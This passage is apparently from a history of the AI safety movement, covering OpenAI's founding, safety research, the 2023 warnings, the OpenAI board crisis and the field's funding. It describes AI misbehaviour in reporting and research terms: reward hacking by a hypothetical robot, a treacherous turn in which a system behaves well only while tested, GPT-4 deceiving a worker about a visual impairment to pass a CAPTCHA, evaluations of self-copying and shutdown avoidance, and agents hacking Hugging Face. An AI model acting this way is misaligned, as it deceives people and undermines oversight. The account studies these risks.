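Altman recruited Greg Brockman, who had just left the payments company Stripe. In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman recalls asking what the lab was for and being told "To build safe human-level AI". About a month later Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park. The guests included Musk, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever, and Paul Christiano, a young computer scientist who worked on alignment. Musk, Sutskever and Christiano had all been in Puerto Rico. The diners agreed that the lab had to be a non-profit, to avoid competing incentives, and had to be at the cutting edge of research.

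The founders announced OpenAI that December with $1 billion in pledges. Most of the money never arrived, though many accounts, including that of Campos and Schiff, say Musk and other donors gave the full amount. OpenAI (2015) named nine backers, among them Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, who had committed the sum "in total". According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or roughly a seventh of the pledge. The company published those figures while Musk was suing it, but his own testimony that he gave $38 million, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), is consistent with them. That article describes the $1 billion as Musk's personal commitment. Publicly it was the group's pledge, though Musk had privately told Brockman and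 Altman that he would cover whatever the others did not provide.

By early 2017 the founders of OpenAI, then a non-profit, had worked out that AGI might cost billions of dollars a year, and they began to discuss a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority stake, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that his terms would let him become a dictator if he chose to. Musk left in February 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm controlled by the non-profit's board and took a large investment from Microsoft. Musk later sued over the change, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

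### Cleaning robots

In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper that made the community's worries much easier for other computer scientists to work on. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, therefore left superintelligence aside and wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They illustrated five kinds of problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

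- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker than going round.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and people don't have time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration.** While experimenting with ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
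- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

None of these problems has an easy fix. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer could penalise the robot for every difference between the room now and the room when it started. But then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can cause harm too. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. It is also unclear what counts as a change. A spinning fan could be a constant feature of the room or something that changes every moment, depending on how the program describes it.

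A graduate student could run experiments on problems like these without an opinion about extinction. Christiano and Brockman, who announced the paper for OpenAI, hoped it would inspire more people to work on safety. But none of the five problems is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a capable system behaves well because people are testing it. A researcher could make good progress on the vase and wrapper problems and still have no way to detect this behavior.

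### The gradualists

Campos and Schiff see 2015 and 2016 as the start of a shift in power from MIRI towards people closer to effective altruism, above all Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky. Unlike MIRI, the newcomers thought the technical problems were hard but probably solvable, and they expected AI to improve gradually.

If progress was gradual, as Hanson had also predicted in his debate with Yudkowsky, experiments on today's models would be useful because the dangerous systems would resemble slightly weaker ones that people had already studied. MIRI's side could cite AlphaZero as an example of fast progress. This DeepMind program went from playing Go poorly to playing far better than the world champions after a few dozen hours of training. But Go, unlike most useful work, has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing itself millions of times without acting in the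 real world.

The gradualists also controlled grant money and held positions at OpenAI. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the grantmaker that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded. It made AI risk a priority in 2016, and its large grant to OpenAI the next year came with a board seat for Karnofsky. Christiano, like Amodei, led OpenAI's safety team for a time.

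Their best-known result came in 2017, when Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others at OpenAI and DeepMind found a way to train a system on a goal that nobody could write down. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip they preferred from each pair. A second program learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip.

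OpenAI later used the same method to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which answered questions politely. A technique from safety research thus helped create the product that set off the race between AI companies. Members of the community call such an effect a "capabilities externality". Christiano and his colleagues might correctly reply that a model that does what people prefer is safer than one that doesn't, but such a model is also much easier to sell.

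### Russell's centre at Berkeley

Russell gave the subject a base in mainstream computer science. In 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where doctoral students could work on alignment under a professor whose textbook they had probably used as undergraduates. He argued that the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective was a mistake, and that a machine should instead be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour.

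Russell and three Berkeley colleagues showed how this could help with switching a machine off. Suppose a robot has a plan whose value to its owner is U. The owner knows U but the robot doesn't. The robot can go ahead, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the owner decide whether to switch it off. A sensible owner will allow the plan only if U is positive, so proposing it is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. This is never less than the value of going ahead, E[U], or of switching off, which is 0.

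If a robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking the owner first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner vetoes the plan if it is bad, so the robot has an incentive to keep its off switch working.

The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner approves plans at random half the time, asking is worth only 1, and the robot does better by ignoring the switch. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by asking, even if it is wrong. Nobody yet knows how to make a large language model reason this way. But the argument was short, precise and easy to criticise, so it suited academic research.

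### Anthropic, ARC and METR

Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, including Olah. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop AI safely, and wanted a company where safety researchers could study the most capable models. To do that they had to build such models, and Anthropic soon became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

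Christiano left at about the same time but started a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), to work on the theory of alignment. In 2022 it added a team under Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, to test whether models had become dangerous. OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4, and Barnes and her colleagues checked whether it could acquire money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. They concluded that it could not. In one exercise GPT-4 told a freelance worker that it had a visual impairment, to get the worker to solve a test designed to keep out bots. News outlets around the world reported the story, often without mentioning that a researcher was prompting the model and carrying out steps for it.

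The team became an independent organisation, METR, at the end of 2023. By then it had helped popularise *responsible scaling policies*, in which a company promises to have certain safeguards ready before its models reach certain levels of ability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Companies write these policies themselves and can change them, so an outside evaluator has influence only while they cooperate.

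### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Within weeks FLI published a second, much stronger open letter. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Musk, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner from Montreal, all signed, and more than 30,000 others eventually did too. FLI removed some early signatures that turned out to be fake. No major lab paused, and Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

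Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. On 29 March he wrote in *Time* that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He said countries should track the sale of AI chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky answered that he was describing how states would enforce a treaty, and that every serious treaty rests on the threat of force. On 30 March a reporter asked about the article at a White House briefing.

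On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google. He was 75 and ready to retire, and he also wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He no longer thought machines would take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people, partly because many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it all at once, which brains cannot do. He wanted far more research on how to keep control of AI, but he did not call for a pause, which he thought unrealistic.

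Bengio changed his mind more gradually. He had advised OpenAI at its founding, but later said he had not taken the danger seriously enough. In May he published an essay on how an AI could come to act against human interests, and told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In July he testified to a Senate subcommittee beside Russell and Amodei, and urged governments to regulate AI and fund safety research. Hinton and Bengio mattered because nobody could dismiss them as outsiders who did not understand neural networks. But Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared their Turing Award, thought the fear of extinction was absurd.

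The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement on 30 May saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, with hundreds of professors and other researchers. The statement didn't call for any specific action, so people who were racing to build AGI could sign the same text as people who wanted to stop them, and no signatory had to do anything afterwards.

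### London

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May 2023. His government had just promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and in June he chose Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, an investor, had recently written in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". Bengio and Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board, as did the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its first partners included ARC's testing team and the Center for AI Safety. *Politico* reported in September that people with ties to effective altruism had become influential in Sunak's AI policy.

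In November Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm. Several companies made a voluntary agreement to let governments test their models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute, where Christiano became the first head of AI safety.

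More than a hundred unions, charities and researchers complained that the summit neglected harms that were already happening. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made a similar point in London that week. When an old man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, is that not existential for him?

### Washington

The community's route into Washington was less public. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for the launch of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was also funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told *Politico* that the fellows would steer Congress towards focusing on distant catastrophes and adopting licensing rules that would protect leading companies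 such as OpenAI and Anthropic from competition.

Horizon denied that it was promoting an agenda through its fellows. Scientific societies had already been paying for congressional fellows since the 1970s, and in December *Politico* itself reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were supporting AI fellows in the Senate through one such programme. That is a fair defence of outside funding, but it is hardly reassuring about who advises senators. The reporting showed that the fellows had access, but it is much harder to tell whether they changed any laws, since Congress passed no major AI safety bill that year.

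The evidence of influence on the White House is better. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. *Politico* found that the RAND Corporation, a think tank with Open Philanthropy funding, had helped draft the order. The order also contained long passages on discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, so no single camp wrote it.

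### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who made the decision were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner and McCauley had links to effective altruism. Toner worked at the Georgetown centre and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had sat on the board of a leading effective altruist charity.

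The directors formally had the power they needed, because the non-profit controlled the company and their duty was to its mission rather than to investors. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Sutskever changed sides and signed the employees' letter. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

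Toner's account and a law firm's review both make Altman's dismissal look more like a dispute over honesty than an attempt to halt AGI. Many people assumed that worried directors had tried to stop a dangerous technology, and *Timeline of AI safety* records the view that Altman's return was a defeat for AI safety, since he wanted to move fast. The directors never said that they had dismissed him over a particular danger. Toner later explained that Altman had repeatedly misled them, including about the company's safety procedures, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The law firm, hired by OpenAI's new board, found a breakdown of trust and no concern about product safety or the pace of development. That doesn't entirely agree with Toner's account, which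 does include safety, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling superintelligence with him, resigned the same week, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike then joined Anthropic.

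## Who pays for it?

Most of the charitable money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give it through Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn is the other major long-term donor. Elon Musk, the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried each gave or promised a large sum. Peter Thiel, who supported Yudkowsky's institute in its early years, gave far less than any of these donors. Governments and AI companies now pay for a growing part of the work. Anthropic's founders and staff could soon outspend everyone else if they keep their pledges and decide to spend the money on this work.

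### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna worked with GiveWell to set up a separate research group, which became Coefficient, instead of hiring staff for their foundation, Good Ventures. In an account published by Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna recalls that they always wanted other donors to use the group too. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient had given away about $7 billion by September 2026, mostly the couple's money. Most of that went to causes other than AI risk, such as global health and farm animal welfare.

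By 2023 Coefficient Giving had given about $330 million to reduce risks from AI. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Together these figures come to about $850 million by the end of 2025 and $1.85 billion by the end of 2026. The true total may be higher, because the recent figures may not include all of its policy grants.

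Coefficient gives two main reasons for the hurry. Its staff think AI could transform the world within a few years, and they expect a wave of new donors, so they want organisations to be large enough to use the money when it comes.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists work the earlier grants paid for, including Cybench, a Stanford test of how well models can hack; research on securing AI chips at the think tanks RAND and CNAS; and online courses that trained more than 4,500 people. It also lists MATS, the mentoring programme once called SERI MATS, which reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

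The new grants are much bigger. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. It also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute, 12 days after first speaking to him. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the lead investigator. This helps applicants who are short of time, but leaves fewer people to catch a bad idea.

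This income can be uneven, as it has been for Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to resist. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and it lived off its savings. Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025 and has since recommended more than $70 million over two years. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the breach.

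### Tallinn, Musk and Buterin

Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has given $150 million since 2019, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The fund asks several advisers to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant organisation. A computer program then lets the advisers take turns spending small amounts on whatever they rate highest. One enthusiastic adviser can therefore get an organisation funded even if the others are unimpressed. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the fund made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025, and that Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches.

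Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million in January 2015, shortly after its conference in Puerto Rico. FLI used the money to run a competition for research grants. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 shared about $7 million in the first round. Some of that $7 million came from Open Philanthropy. Many of the academics had never been offered money to work on AI safety before.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a far larger gift to FLI in 2021. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, had sent him half of all their tokens without asking, and he gave some of them, worth about $665 million on paper, to FLI. FLI could not sell so many tokens without driving down the price, so it had less than that to spend, but the gift still made a small charity rich. FLI soon announced a $25 million grants programme and doctoral fellowships named after Buterin.

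### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried built his fortune partly to give it away. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) describes a lunch in 2012 at which William MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", meaning to take a well-paid job so he could donate more. Bankman-Fried went into finance and then founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

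In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion that year on improving the long-term future. By the autumn it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, preventing pandemics and other causes. Then FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed. Bankman-Fried had misused customers' deposits, and he is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. The fund's staff resigned in November and warned that it probably could not pay many of its grants. People who had left jobs because they were promised grants lost their income, and FTX's bankruptcy lawyers tried to recover money from organisations that had already received it. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million.

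*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the field lost about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. That is small by 2026 standards, but the loss left the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Bankman-Fried had also put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, far more than he gave to AI safety. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

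### Governments and companies

Britain's £100 million taskforce of 2023 was one of the first large public commitments. In the United States, the National Science Foundation ran a $10.9 million AI safety programme with Open Philanthropy, so the same private donor was also behind some of the public funding. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that government safety institutes had struggled to keep staff.

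AI companies pay for safety research mostly by employing the researchers. Nobody has a good total, since the companies don't report this spending separately and much of the work also improves their products. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025. The foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, including an "AI resilience" programme led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. According to Fortune (2026), this programme focuses on the "new challenges" that come with more capable AI.

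The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives these estimates for AI safety grants from the largest funders:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Adviser to several rich donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Part-owner of OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
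| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Tallinn's grant programme |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation |

With a few smaller funders, the total is about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are guesses. The compilers estimated Longview's figure by doubling the growth in a running total on its website during the first half of the year. Their $400 million for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million because they added up published grants from two of its funds.

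By these estimates, Coefficient supplied about 70% of the money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient's share at 30 to 40%, but that is a share of funding from all sources.

### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic priced its first public share offering on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share. It raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Its seven co-founders had already pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each holds about 240 million, so the pledge comes to roughly

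7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8 ≈ $112 billion,

which matches the figure in Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Less than a month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had valued the same promise at the last private share price.

The company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will get the money or when. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell their shares.

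Donations from staff should arrive sooner. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a donation scheme in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add another $53 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They can also put shares in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with no deadline for passing the money on.

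Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the offering, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so unlike a foundation, it doesn't legally have to pay out a minimum each year or publish tax returns. "Decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary," the non-profit scholar Sarah Wolfolds said in eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

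Not all of this money is for AI x-risk. Anthropic says much of its safety research will stay inside the company, and it has suggested using the fund to help people whose jobs AI affects, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). A group of AI workers gave $40 million to help farmed animals (Fore, 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*). But if the founders gave even 5% of their pledge to reducing AI risk, that would be $5.6 billion, about three times what Coefficient will have committed to AI by the end of 2026.

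### Why the totals differ

Critics of the community have published much larger funding totals than its own members usually cite. The best-known come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped the community's donors for years. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that she had counted more than $1 billion by November 2025. In October 2026 her total was $2.879 billion, about $2.034 billion of it from Coefficient. That total excludes another $868 million.

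Weiss-Blatt gets this total by adding past grants, transfers between organisations and the commitments that funders expect to make in 2026. Each choice is defensible, but the total doesn't measure what the community has spent. Some commitments include money for later years, such as Epoch's grant, which covers three years. Including transfers can also mean counting the same money twice. If a donor gives $1 million to a fund and the fund passes it to a laboratory, the total rises by $2 million, though the laboratory received only $1 million. Still, her figure for Coefficient is only about a tenth higher than the $1.85 billion that Coefficient's own numbers suggest, so she has the scale roughly right, provided readers understand that about half of Coefficient's total dates from 2026.

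The Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, reports that a network of donors around Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the *New York Post*'s article about the report and calls the article deceptive. It also faults the article for quoting the head of Build American AI, an advocacy group with money from AI investors, without saying who funds the group.

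The $5.9 billion is too large to be spending on AI risk. It is much closer to Coefficient's giving to all causes, so Bull Moose probably counted donors' whole philanthropy, including malaria prevention and animal welfare. Coefficient's latest commitment to GiveWell alone, for helping people in poor countries, is $1 billion. Bull Moose attributes only $611 million to donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated the Anthropic founders' pledge at the same $37.8 billion when the company was worth much less. That money is unspent, and nobody has promised it to AI safety.

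Low figures can be just as misleading. The most quoted one, $336 million, comes from a LessWrong analysis of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, which made up about 12% of its giving since 2017, according to Longterm Wiki. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* at one point gives $336 million as Coefficient's spending on every cause since 2011, but the real amount is about 20 times that.

All these totals are tiny beside what companies spend on building AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together put about $400 billion into capital spending in 2025, largely on data centres and chips. At that rate, they would spend Weiss-Blatt's total in under three days and Bull Moose's in under six. But building data centres doesn't persuade anyone that AI is safe, so this comparison doesn't show who has more influence over public opinion. Political spending would be a closer match, and the safety side is a major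 spender there. It had spent $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

### Did the donors manufacture the concern?

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. A more careful version of the charge is that the same few donors may pay for the course where a student first hears about extinction, the institute that hires the student, the fellow who briefs a senator on the institute's report, and the reporter who writes about it. The hostile article *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* describes how Tarbell, a journalism organisation, pays for fellows to cover AI at Bloomberg, *The Guardian*, *Time* and other outlets. A senator could easily mistake all this for several independent warnings.

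Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential but poses "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. He added that we shouldn't doubt a risk is serious just because rich people consider it serious.

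Sacks's evidence is weak. He cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The Dutch figure was even lower, at 36%, though these donors have spent far less on persuading people in the Netherlands. The history also weakens his argument. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried before they had much money, and Hinton came to his fears through his own research. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the public alarm of September 2026 followed a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher.

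There is better evidence that donors influence which ideas get developed. Coefficient says it now helps create organisations it thinks should exist. The founder of Coordinal Research, which closed after Coefficient turned down a $1 million request, described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient has admitted that it was slow to increase funding for technical safety work, and that Good Ventures may not be a good fit for some conservative groups. It asked other donors to correct its blind spots. The public may therefore hear the arguments that Coefficient's staff find convincing more often than others, even if nobody invented the danger.

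### Donors who own shares in Anthropic

Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, and both fund groups that judge AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, worth $124 million, in 2021 and became an observer on its board. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices and consistently puts Anthropic first. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI, including on its ratings. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, wrote a history of the sector with Schiff. It is the main academic account of these donors, and Campos's organisation depends on Tallinn's funding.

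None of this proves that the ratings are biased. SaferAI publishes its method and has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. But *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes a fair comparison with medicine, where an investor in a drug company who also funded the institute testing its drug would have to disclose the connection, whatever the test found. SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest.

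Tallinn has defended investing in AI companies as a way to displace investors who care less about safety. He also pays for campaigns to restrict AI, which would presumably reduce the value of his shares. In 2025 Moskovitz moved an Anthropic stake then worth about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle, so he no longer stands to profit from it personally. Part of the conflict of interest remains, because a higher share price would still give his charitable projects more money.

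Coefficient's family ties to Anthropic are harder to undo. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job there had affected Coefficient's grants. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

METR has tried to avoid the problem by raising money elsewhere, including from the Pew Charitable Trusts. It still needs companies' permission to test their unreleased models, and a company can withdraw that permission after a bad report. Anthropic's new wealth also gives charities that hope for gifts from its employees a reason to be polite about the company, even if nobody there asks them to be. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly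 depends on how much those companies are worth.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In its announcement, Open Philanthropy said it expected to benefit more from the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance than from the research the money funded. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later joined OpenAI.

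Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships, but the decision still wasn't independent. Karnofsky had personal reasons to think well of OpenAI's safety staff. He also knew them much better than an outsider could, which may have given him good evidence that they were serious.

Whether the grant reduced the danger depends on what would have happened without it. Its defenders can argue that OpenAI already had famous backers and would have built the same systems anyway. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, over thirty times as much as the grant. On this view, Open Philanthropy did little to speed OpenAI up and gained a vote in how it was run.

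Critics can reply that OpenAI was much poorer than it looked. Its non-profit raised only about $135 million in donations, so $30 million was more than a fifth of the total. The payments also covered the period after Musk left and before Microsoft invested, when money was short. Even if other donors would have replaced two-thirds of the grant, Open Philanthropy still gave OpenAI $10 million it would not otherwise have had. The grant also made OpenAI look like a respectable place to work to young researchers who worried about AI. The $30 million could instead have supported nearly 160 more research teams at the average cost of those in FLI's competition, which funded 37 for about $7 million.

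The defence is awkward because it requires the grant to have mattered enough to OpenAI to earn a board seat, but not enough to help it build AGI sooner. Both could be true if OpenAI mainly wanted the approval of people who worried about AI, but that approval helped it recruit, which could also have sped up its work.

The board seat achieved less than Open Philanthropy had hoped. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, and the non-profit kept legal control. He left the board in 2021, the year his wife co-founded Anthropic. In 2023 the board used its control to dismiss Altman, but he returned within five days. Karnofsky may have improved decisions in private, but on the public record the money helped OpenAI grow more than it improved oversight of the company.

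## How many people belong to it, and what do they believe?

Probably between one thousand and a few thousand people work full time on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nobody has counted the donors, volunteers and students around them. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in the field gave estimates from 5% to 95% for the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100.

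### Headcounts

The most detailed count is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. McAleese searched for AI safety organisations with help from Google's Gemini, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on AI safety, counting two half-time researchers as one person. He estimated that about 600 people worked in technical research and 500 in policy, campaigning and other non-technical work. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

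These numbers are rough. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The non-technical list includes people who might not consider themselves part of the community. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, accounts for 50, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study AI's present harms, account for 15 each. These three organisations make up about a sixth of the non-technical total. McAleese listed 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

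The growth since 2022 is also less certain than it looks. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for nearly 300 of the 489 non-technical staff on the new list. Either they almost tripled in size in three years, or the original estimate of 100 was too low. Readers also argued about that estimate in the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), where one noted that somebody at the Leverhulme Centre had already been counted under another Cambridge institute.

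Other choices make the count too low. McAleese lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic but leaves out its policy team, although he includes those at OpenAI and DeepMind. He agreed with a commenter that he had missed academics who do safety research outside safety organisations. The commenter also suggested looking harder at Chinese research institutes.

*Loss of control*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, including dangers other than losing control of AI, such as misuse. The charity estimated in January 2023 that 400 people worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, and that about 800 more had supporting roles, such as running offices and training programmes.

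No comparable organisation-by-organisation count seems to exist for 2026. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the number of people working on other causes. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

### How people get in

A typical recruit joins a university discussion group or takes an online course, then applies for a fellowship, which pays newcomers to work with a mentor for a few months. Many first learn about the subject through the charity 80,000 Hours. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, gives the charity's basic pitch, which is that the danger is great and very few people are working on it, so an extra person should make more difference than in a crowded field. This gives 80,000 Hours some reason to prefer low estimates of how many people work in the field, though its own estimate is well above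 McAleese's.

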